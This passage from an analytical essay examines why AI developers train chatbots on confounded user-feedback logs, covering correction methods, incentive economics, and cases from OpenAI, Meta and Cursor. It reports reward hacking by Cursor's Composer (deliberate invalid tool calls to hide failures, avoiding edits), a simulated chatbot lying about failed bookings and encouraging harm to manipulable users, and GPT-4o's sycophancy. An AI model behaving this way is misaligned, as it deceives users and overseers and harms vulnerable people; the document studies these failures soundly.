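Chatbot developers can record how the system chose its answer by storing the prompt, the model version and the probability of each response. This is far easier than reconstructing an auction, as Facebook's advertisers would have to do. But the log does not show why a user picked a particular model or asked a particular question, and 5,000 features were not enough to make up for a similar gap at Facebook.

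### Corrections for mistaken and missing ratings

Other researchers have tried to correct logged feedback while training the reward model. *CausalRM* (Wang et al., March 2026) addresses mistaken feedback and feedback that users never give.

To correct for mistaken ratings, they change the formula that scores the reward model during training so that the errors cancel out on average. The same idea applies to a single approval rate. Suppose 10 percent of satisfied users press thumbs-down by mistake and 20 percent of dissatisfied users press thumbs-up. If the true approval rate is *p*, the logged rate will be 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so a logged rate of 62 percent implies a true rate of 60 percent. The correction works only if the developer has the error rates right. If nobody actually pressed the wrong button, the true rate was 62 percent, and the correction would wrongly lower it to 60.

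To correct for missing feedback, CausalRM estimates the probability that a user will rate a response and divides each rating by that probability, much as Chatbot Arena weights its votes. The reward model then learns from a mix of responses closer to the mix people receive.

A weight of this kind is the same for everyone who read the same response, so it would not correct the bias in the earlier example, where half of the satisfied readers of terse answers left without rating. Measured approval would stay at 54 percent instead of the true 70.

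CausalRM reports large gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. But the reward models were tested on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain explicit ratings rather than usage logs, so the flaws of a real log had to be added artificially.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a related paper on clicks and copies, describes such a simulation on the same three datasets. Wang and colleagues set each response's probability of drawing a reaction according to its true rating, then recorded a "copy" only if the rating was good and the simulated user reacted. They treated all other responses as unlabelled.

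The ImplicitRM method estimates why a user did not copy a response. Suppose the model currently predicts an 80 percent chance that the user liked the response and a 20 percent chance that the user was inclined to react. The chance that the user does not copy it is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. If the user did not copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.84, or 76 percent. Training therefore treats the uncopied response as mostly a good example, whereas a simpler method would count it as bad.

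ImplicitRM's scores explained 52 percent of the variation in true preferences on UltraFeedback, compared with 15 percent for a method that counted every response that users didn't copy as bad. The figures were 31 and 12 percent on HelpSteer, and 79 and 55 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM's advantage on UltraFeedback was much smaller when most satisfied users reacted, because few good responses then went unlabelled.

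As with thumbs ratings, many combinations of the two probabilities would produce the same log, so ImplicitRM has to use patterns across responses to distinguish them. It also assumes that a copy always means approval, although some people copy an answer to complain about it.

The simulation also left out the kind of confounding that affected the medical chatbot. Good results in the simulation show that the method can recover missing ratings of a known kind, but not that it can make logged feedback equivalent to experimental feedback.

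*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on logged production traffic to predict whether a response would receive a "love" reaction, with every response that lacked one counted as a negative. The researchers used its predictions to evaluate changes to the language model before release and as one of three training rewards, along with helpfulness and safety. The trained language model received love reactions more often. This result supports using a log to increase what it records, but it doesn't show whether users who never leave reactions were also happier.

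### A small experiment and replayed models

Jin and Syrgkanis split the task in two rather than rely on correcting the log. A small experiment that randomly assigns each user a model measures how people rate different responses. The developer then reruns every model on stored prompts to see which responses each one produces, which requires no users.

Suppose that users in the experiment give concise summaries an average score of 0.7 and long ones 0.6. Replay shows that model A writes concise summaries 90 percent of the time and model B 30 percent. The estimated values are

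- model A: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69
- model B: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.63

If *r*(*x*, *m*) is the average score that response *m* to prompt *x* gets in the experiment, a model's value for that prompt is the average of *r*(*x*, *m*) over the responses the model produces. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this formula, which doesn't use the log, gives each model's true value. The log can still reduce variance by helping to estimate *r* more precisely.

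The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets.
2. Replay produces the same kinds of responses as real use, and the experiment covered those kinds.
3. The log and the experiment record the same outcome, and the same user would judge the same response in the same way in either.
4. Once the developer knows the prompt and the model, nothing else about the user affects the response.
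5. The prompts in the experiment come from the same population as the prompts the developer cares about.

The fourth assumption limits the theorem to a single prompt and response, so developers of coding agents and companion chatbots would need a different method for much of what they want to learn.

#### What the log added

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating *r*. In the first benchmark, 20 models summarized 48 news articles, and a language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers invented four types of user who weighted these qualities differently. They built a confounded log by sending each type toward particular models, and an experimental dataset by assigning models at random.

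Each method then recommended a model for each new article. The researchers measured regret, the difference in quality between the best model's summary and the recommended model's. The table shows averages over 48 combinations of settings such as the amount of data and the strength of confounding.

| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (CVCI) | Mixes logged and experimental ratings, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
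| Log only | Uses only logged ratings | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Predicts from the log, then corrects with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Pooled residual | Predicts from the log, then fits the remaining error on both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation | Learns useful features from the log, then fits experimental ratings | 5.62 | 77.6% |

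The pooled method resembles the weighted average described above, except that it uses held-out experimental ratings to choose the weight. It ranked first, but its lead over the log-only method was small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

Regret changed with budget as the bias and variance calculation predicts. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, the log-only method had a regret of 0.0128 and the experiment-only method 0.0170. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment-only method's regret fell to 0.0121. Increasing the log to 20,000 ratings lowered the log-only method's regret only to 0.0123. At the illustrative prices above, $400 of experimental ratings gave only slightly lower regret than $2 of logged ones.

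Chance also affected these figures. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0140 in the runs with the larger log and 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller one. Small differences between methods may therefore be due to chance.

The log was less helpful when the researchers changed the scoring so that users gave nearly all-or-nothing verdicts. Average regret rose to 0.0376 for the experiment-only method and 0.0423 for the pooled method, which had previously had the lower regret of the two.

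The choice of method also depends on the question. The representation method was the worst at picking a model for each article but the most accurate at estimating each model's average quality. Its typical error in estimating average quality was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the log-only method and 0.084 for the experiment-only method.

In the second benchmark, coding agents had written patches for real software problems. The representation method learned from features such as a patch's size and focus. It was among the best methods when users cared mainly about those features. But it fell behind methods based on logged ratings when the score depended mostly on whether the patch fixed the problem, because size and focus carry little information about that.

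The responses in both benchmarks came from real models, but the researchers constructed the logs and experiments themselves. They advise developers to confirm any choice with a live randomized test before deploying a model.

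## Why a developer may prefer confounded feedback

Below the budget threshold, a log is more accurate than an experiment, so a developer that relies on logs may be serving its users well. A developer relies on logs too much if it would choose an experiment after counting every loss from its mistakes, including losses to other people. Five mechanisms could cause this overreliance.

### Managers see prices more easily than bias

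Suppose a manager has to cut the cost of training data by a fifth. Paid labels appear on an invoice, and a randomized test delays a release and may annoy users, but the accounts don't show the bias in logged feedback. The manager can meet the target by replacing labels with logs, months before anyone notices a problem with the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, because the tests don't cover them. In a simple case, the employer measures one task exactly and the other not at all. The best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is then

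reward = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is how much time an extra hour on the first takes from the second. Suppose an hour spent cutting data costs saves $100, an hour spent checking for bias is worth $150, and each hour of cutting takes half an hour from checking. The best reward is 100 − 0.5 × 150 = $25. If each hour of cutting took 48 minutes from checking, the formula would give −$20, and the company should pay no bonus for savings at all.

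A company could avoid the problem by not rewarding savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best for a building contractor when the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail. Without a bonus, the contractor will still work a certain number of hours and divide them as the customer asks, but a contractor paid a bonus for speed would put all their effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could likewise make a separate team responsible for finding bias.

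Fixed pay removes a reason to ignore bias, but it doesn't reveal how large the bias is. Somebody still has to approve an experiment to measure it, without knowing whether it will find anything. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for well-being, points out that developers can cheaply collect preferences from a single session but rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Companies find some biases without an experiment. For example, Nie and colleagues noticed that Meta's models for predicting thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often wait for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up. The mechanism matters most for biases that companies can't see without an experiment.

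### Users bear part of the harm

If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a lump is harmless, that person bears most of the loss. A company that counts only its own share of such losses will spend too little on accurate feedback.

Users can respond by leaving, and a company's bad reputation can deter future customers. Much of the evidence on this concerns sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice sycophancy stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which users know how sycophantic AI systems are on average and discount the advice accordingly. Sycophancy then does not distort their choices on average, although it still misleads users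 who underestimate it.

Many users may not realize they have a reason to leave, because they see one answer and can't compare its results with those of the answer they didn't get. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, assigned at random. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The other person in the conflict may also be harmed, but if they were never a customer, they can't punish the company by leaving.

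A company that cares about its reputation may have a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is in their field. In this analysis, no pattern of checking by users makes truthful answers the company's best policy. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best to shift some answers toward what users already believe. If they check all answers equally often, it does best to exaggerate how far its answers depart from those beliefs.

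Competition may not help if users choose mainly by price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that adapt another company's AI model to their own products, and finds that stronger price competition leads them to use less data to adapt it. The paper's result does not address whether the data is confounded, but it shows that the threat of losing customers can push companies to economize on training.

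#### A model that harmed only a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when some users approve of harmful answers. The researchers simulated the users with language models, which rated the chatbot's replies and in some tasks also wrote follow-up messages. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers marked especially well-rated conversations as thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and collected new conversations.

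In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with software that always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

At first, all of the simulated users could be manipulated in this way. The researchers then repeated the therapy task with a mix of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2 percent of users were manipulable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The same thing happened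 when the manipulable users were not described as gullible in their backgrounds.

This behaviour was hard to see in average scores. If 2 percent of users are manipulable and only they get harmful replies, 98 percent of replies are harmless. The chatbot trained with that share of manipulable users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies.

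Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

The fault in this study was the wrong outcome measure, not confounding. The training rewarded approval, and some users approved of replies that harmed them. Even if a coin flip had decided who received encouragement, the manipulable users would still have approved of it, and the chatbot could have learned the same behaviour. A developer would have had to measure whether users were better off and check vulnerable users separately.

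The simulation shows that such training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so with real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations involving real and simulated users and found the simulated ones much more sycophantic, which is a reason for caution in applying the simulation's result to real users. Evidence from real use is consistent with the concern but less direct. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might undermine people's judgement, for instance by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential for this. Conversations with more of this potential received higher approval ratings, but the ratings came from logs rather than an experiment, so differences between users could explain part of the gap.

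Averages can hide losses in ordinary products too, even when the data come from randomized tests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes changes to Pinterest's recommendations that improved its home feed's overall figures. Measurements over a longer period showed that retention and engagement were falling among users outside the core group.

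### A biased log may be good for revenue

A company has even less reason to correct a bias that raises its income. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that a ten-point higher share of love reactions on a Meta AI user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The most aggressive training for love reactions increased them by 28 percent in a live test, while the model's average helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The model also said "bye" more often, because users tend to leave a love reaction at the end of a conversation.

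Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They generated several replies at each turn and picked one using predictions of how users would react. In simulated conversations, picking replies only to make users agree with the chatbot raised predicted retention 95 percent as much as using a balanced set of signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to users revealing less about themselves rather than feeling better. Slingshot used the balanced set for the version it released.

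But a company that wants revenue also has a good reason to run experiments. Its logs record which users stay, but it needs a randomized test to learn what makes them stay. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Lonely users may be more likely both to have romantic conversations and to keep talking whatever the chatbot says. If so, making the chatbot more romantic might gain the company little, and a test would reveal that. The profit motive therefore better explains why a company would use a poor outcome measure than why it would rely on confounded data. It favours relying on logs only if their bias happens to push the model toward behaviour that raises revenue, because the company's sales then give it no reason to look for the error.

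More engagement does not necessarily make users worse off, either. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that sometimes tells people they need support when they don't. Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of needing support and will chat only if that chance seems to be at least 50 percent. If the chatbot always tells users who need support that they need it, and tells users who don't the same thing 43 percent of the time, the chance of a conversation rises from zero to 60 percent. The user's expected payoff stays the same because the useful conversations make up for the unnecessary ones. This result requires users to know how often the chatbot misleads them, and real users probably don't. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that people who used Ash more had larger improvements in their symptoms, though this association does not show that the extra use caused the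 improvement.

### Rivals can copy what an experiment teaches

Suppose a company could spend $400,000 on an experiment to learn whether people make better medical decisions after short answers. If it then shortens its answers, rivals can see the change and copy it without paying for the experiment. If the result is worth $300,000 to each of three companies, it is worth $900,000 in total, but a company that paid for the experiment alone would lose $100,000. A company's log is harder to copy because its rivals never see it.

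Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analyse this problem for several players who face the same uncertain options and can learn from one another's attempts. Each player has a reason to let the others experiment. But there is also an encouragement effect, where a player may experiment more now to bring forward the others' experiments and learn from them.

How much experimentation is lost depends on what the players can see and how they respond to one another. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack) studies a game in which a single success proves that the risky option is better. If everyone can see all the results, the players give up as soon as a lone player would, even though the group would benefit from continuing. The problem can be less severe when each player's results are private. *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games* (Hörner,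 Klein and Rady) shows that players can reach the efficient amount of experimentation in a broad class of these games. The usual result that players experiment too little comes from assuming that their strategies depend only on their current beliefs, and not on how others have behaved.

AI companies can keep many of their results private, and much of what they test is useful only to them. When Meta compares two versions of its own model, rivals learn little they could apply to theirs. The incentive to rely on rivals' experiments is therefore weak for release decisions and stronger for general questions, such as which kinds of advice help people over several months. Companies could share the cost of answering these questions, but each would still have a reason to let the others pay.

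### Large companies get logs as a by-product

A company with a popular chatbot collects logs just by running it. Smaller rivals can hire the same annotators but can't buy the same logs, so the large company has a reason to build its training around data that only it has.

Meta's results show how valuable a company's own traffic can be. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's users and the other on prompts from earlier versions' users. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts produced 10.6 percent more engagement depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. If Meta's own older data were a poor substitute, a rival's data might be worse still. But the advantage came from the prompts, and Meta trained its main reward model on paid annotators' judgements, so it benefited from knowing what its users were asking without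 having to treat their clicks as reliable judgements.

A large user base also makes randomized tests easier to run. A large log therefore leads a company to rely on it too much only if the company skips tests worth running.

This mechanism also fits poorly with the claim about budgets. Companies with the most logs tend to be large and may be under the least pressure to save money. A small developer with a tight budget has few users to learn from, so it may have to choose between paid labels and AI feedback.

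### Models may replace both kinds of human feedback

Developers with tight budgets may turn to AI feedback and automatic checks instead of logged user feedback. A model's judgements cost about as little as logged ratings and don't require any users. Budget pressure could therefore reduce the use of logged feedback, paid labels and randomized tests, all three, and the main risk would then be errors in the judging model instead of confounding.

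Zhu and colleagues compared their simulated users with 16 live experiments. When the simulation and the live experiment both found a significant difference between two versions, they agreed on its direction 86 percent of the time. The simulation lets Slingshot discard poor versions without exposing users to them, but the researchers still used a live test to confirm their final choice.

User logs are harder to replace for social chat, because replies can't be checked automatically. Some AI feedback also depends on logs. Slingshot's model for scoring replies learned from the recorded behaviour of real users, so any confounding in those records could affect its scores. A developer could stop training directly on logs and still pass on the logs' bias through an AI judge.

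If budget pressure favours confounded feedback, developers with less money should use more logs relative to labels and tests. If AI feedback is replacing feedback from people, logs, labels and tests should all become less common. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to know how developers' sources of feedback have changed over time, including what data developers used to train their AI judges.

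### Two companies with equal budgets

Suppose two companies sell the same medical chatbot, and each can spend up to $5,000 to learn what share of users a certain kind of answer helps. Both already have a log that gives an estimate five percentage points off, and an unbiased experimental rating costs $2. A five-point error causes $20,000 of harm, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The law requires one company to pay for all the harm, while the other loses only $200, from customers who leave.

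The company that isn't liable will use the log. It would need 100 experimental ratings, costing $200, just to match the log's accuracy, and it has only $200 to lose. For the liable company, the expected cost of an experiment with *n* ratings is

2*n* + 2,000,000 / *n*

where the first term is the price of the ratings and the second is the expected harm from chance error. The total is lowest at 1,000 ratings, which cost $2,000 and leave $2,000 of expected harm.

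| | Not liable | Liable |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss from a five-point error | $200 | $20,000 |
| What it buys | Nothing beyond the log | 1,000 experimental ratings |
| Spending on ratings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm to everyone | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The two companies have equal budgets, so the difference in their choices comes from who pays for the harm. A larger budget would not change what the first company buys. But if both budgets fell to $100, the liable company could afford only 50 ratings. These would be less accurate than the log, so it would also have to rely mainly on the log.

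If an AI judge cost $25 and were off by three points, the company that isn't liable would use it instead of the log, since its expected loss would fall from $200 to $72. The liable company would still prefer the experiment, because a three-point error would cost it $7,200.

A company liable for harm caused by its chatbot would have a reason to measure whether answers improved people's health instead of whether users liked them. But it would pay only for harm that somebody could trace to the chatbot. A patient might be able to prove that bad advice delayed treatment, while someone whose friendship ended after months of flattering advice probably couldn't prove that the advice was to blame. Liability could also discourage some tests, because the company might fear that a patient's lawyer would use the results against it.

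## What AI companies have done

If budget pressure favours confounded feedback, it should lead developers with little money or a great many users to train more on logs. It should also lead companies to change their terms of use so that they can train on more of their customers' chats. Spending on paid labels, randomized tests and other costly sources should fall, or at least grow more slowly than the use of logs.

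Companies with many users train on their behavior, and several have expanded their rights to use chats. But leading developers have also been spending more on human experts, and the model behind the best-known failure of user feedback passed a randomized test before its public release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. According to OpenAI, the April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data.

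One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can together cause training to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If one change adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. If a second change adds another 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.12. A developer that tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong. These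 numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of the employees who try each new model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it released the model.

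The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The news site The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. It also reports that the model won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that return rates had become the product's main measure of success.

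OpenAI's explanations leave some doubt about whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes the ratings as part of how the company teaches its models in general, while a longer post three days later presents them as an additional signal in the GPT-4o update.

#### Why the randomized test did not help

The thumbs ratings may well have been confounded, because users decided what to ask and whether to rate the answer. But the A/B test assigned the new model at random, so confounding can't explain why users liked it there too. The ratings and the test gave the same result because people did approve of the flattering answers, at least at first.

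They shared a flawed outcome measure. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and none of these shows whether an answer was good for the person who got it. Testing on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Cheng and colleagues' randomized experiment also found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more.

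The useful warning came from a few employees who talked to the model, which costs very little. Their judgement did not come from logs or an experiment. It helped because they were checking whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should, which the other tests did not measure.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, a trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which takes longer and so costs more to measure than a thumbs-up.

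*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that if a company keeps an update only when it improves retention, each decision works like a step of reinforcement learning with retention as the reward. A company could therefore push its model toward flattery without training on user feedback. The push would be much weaker than training, because five updates a year give only five yes-or-no decisions, whereas training uses a score for every answer. In April 2025, though, OpenAI's training signal and its release test both favoured user approval, so the test was a poor check on the training.

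### Meta's love reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of using live user feedback in a general chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which the paper calls a love reaction. Meta used a reward model that predicts these reactions to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The researchers chose the log because it was closer to ordinary users, arguing that the guidelines expert annotators follow may not match what those users want. They did not cite cost as a motive, and they kept paying for labels. Most of the reward came from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons.

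Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so collecting the 100,000 hearted messages in the training data would have taken about 100 million messages. A small company could not have collected that many, even if it wanted to save money on labels.

The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned users to them.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
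|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Adding a new signal reduces the old signals' share of the total weight. Helpfulness makes up 70 percent of the total in the baseline, 64 percent in the moderate version and 54 percent in the aggressive one, although nobody lowered its weight. OpenAI described something similar in GPT-4o.

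The goodbyes are probably the clearest published example of confounding in a chatbot's training signal. People tend to leave hearts as a conversation ends, so the ending influenced both the reply and the user's judgement of it. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model could see up to ten earlier turns, so it had some chance of telling a real farewell from a premature one, but it did not do so reliably. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

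An offline test of the reward model would not have exposed this, because the model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The researchers propose using the score to screen new versions before release, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A model trained on logs would then replace some randomized testing, as the claim about budgets predicts. But Meta needed ten A/B tests to find out that the score could be trusted, and it still ran another on the versions trained with the reward model.

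Even that last test, in which each version answered a million prompts, was small for what it measured. Hearts are so rare that the 16σ²/δ² rule calls for about 1.7 million prompts per version to detect a 9.7 percent increase reliably. The 95 percent interval for the moderate version's increase ran from about 0.7 percent to about 19 percent. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

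### Cursor's two models

Cursor relies on user behaviour more openly than any of the large chatbot companies. Its Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues say that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months, whereas Cursor can release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

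Tab's reward reflects the fact that a bad suggestion is worse than none. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had far fewer to reject.

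An older approach leaves the suggestion model unchanged and filters its output. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant that scored each possible suggestion using 11 features of the situation and hid those below 15 percent. They think the score predicted whether users would accept a suggestion, though GitHub had not said so.

Cursor takes care to preserve the random choice of suggestions that makes Tab's records partly experimental. Its training formula gives an unbiased estimate only if the suggestions come from the version being trained, so Cursor releases new versions often. With enough users, a company can get feedback on which suggestion to show that is both cheap and largely unconfounded, whereas the claim about budgets assumes that a developer must give up one to get the other.

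#### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, writes and edits code over many steps. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues added live feedback because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They can release a retrained version as often as every five hours, and before each release they run offline tests to check that it has not become worse.

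In the A/B test described earlier, which showed gains of 2 to 3 percent, Composer also responded 10.3 percent faster. Some users may have been less dissatisfied because they waited less, so the test does not show how much the edits themselves improved.

Composer also found two ways to collect reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure out of the data. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 20 percent chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

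In the second exploit, which was harder to spot, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, so the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

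In the first exploit, Cursor's own rule determined which results entered the data. In the second, the reward did not penalize doing nothing. A randomized test that used the same reward would have had the same faults, so neither exploit came from confounding.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice them. This is plausible for code, which often fails in front of the person who asked for it, but less so for advice. Users who tested GPT-4o liked its flattery, so their reactions gave OpenAI no reason to look for a problem.

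Cursor fits the prediction that companies with many users will train on logs, but it fits the budget explanation less well because its maker was growing exceptionally fast.

### Spending on people and environments

#### Human experts

Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, quotes an estimate that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data, and that budgets were rising. This suggests that developers were not replacing labels with logs to save money, since the companies that sell labels should then be struggling. However, the estimate came from Garrett Lord, the chief executive of the data vendor Handshake, who benefits if the market looks large.

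Other estimates are higher. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge, reports that investors and industry insiders put spending on training data at over $10 billion that year. Nearly all of it came from about five companies, an average of well over $1 billion each. The article adds that nobody has good statistics.

Vendors' revenue is better evidence. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information based on a financial document from Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and evaluate models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from developers of foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports a consistent figure of more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors,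 or about $133 each.

Developers now spend much of this money on worked solutions and detailed rubrics written by experts, rather than on ratings. One rubric can take ten hours or more. According to the same article from The Verge, developers have moved somewhat away from simple preference data partly because a model trained on which answers people like may learn to compliment the user instead of checking its facts. The newer data is more expensive. Edwin Chen, who runs the vendor Surge AI, says demand for the older kinds of data is still growing too.

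Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, notes that data vendors use frontier models to generate data and judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor spends more on this computation than on its own employees. Part of what developers buy from companies like Mercor may therefore be AI feedback.

#### Developers with smaller budgets

Spending by Chinese developers gives a rough indication of what AI companies do when they have less money. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, traces the figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. That is about $83 million per lab, less than a tenth of Lord's estimate for a leading company. The gap is partly due to the Chinese figure excluding what the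 labs spend at home. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) also notes that the figure covers labelling services broadly, with no separate amount for training environments.

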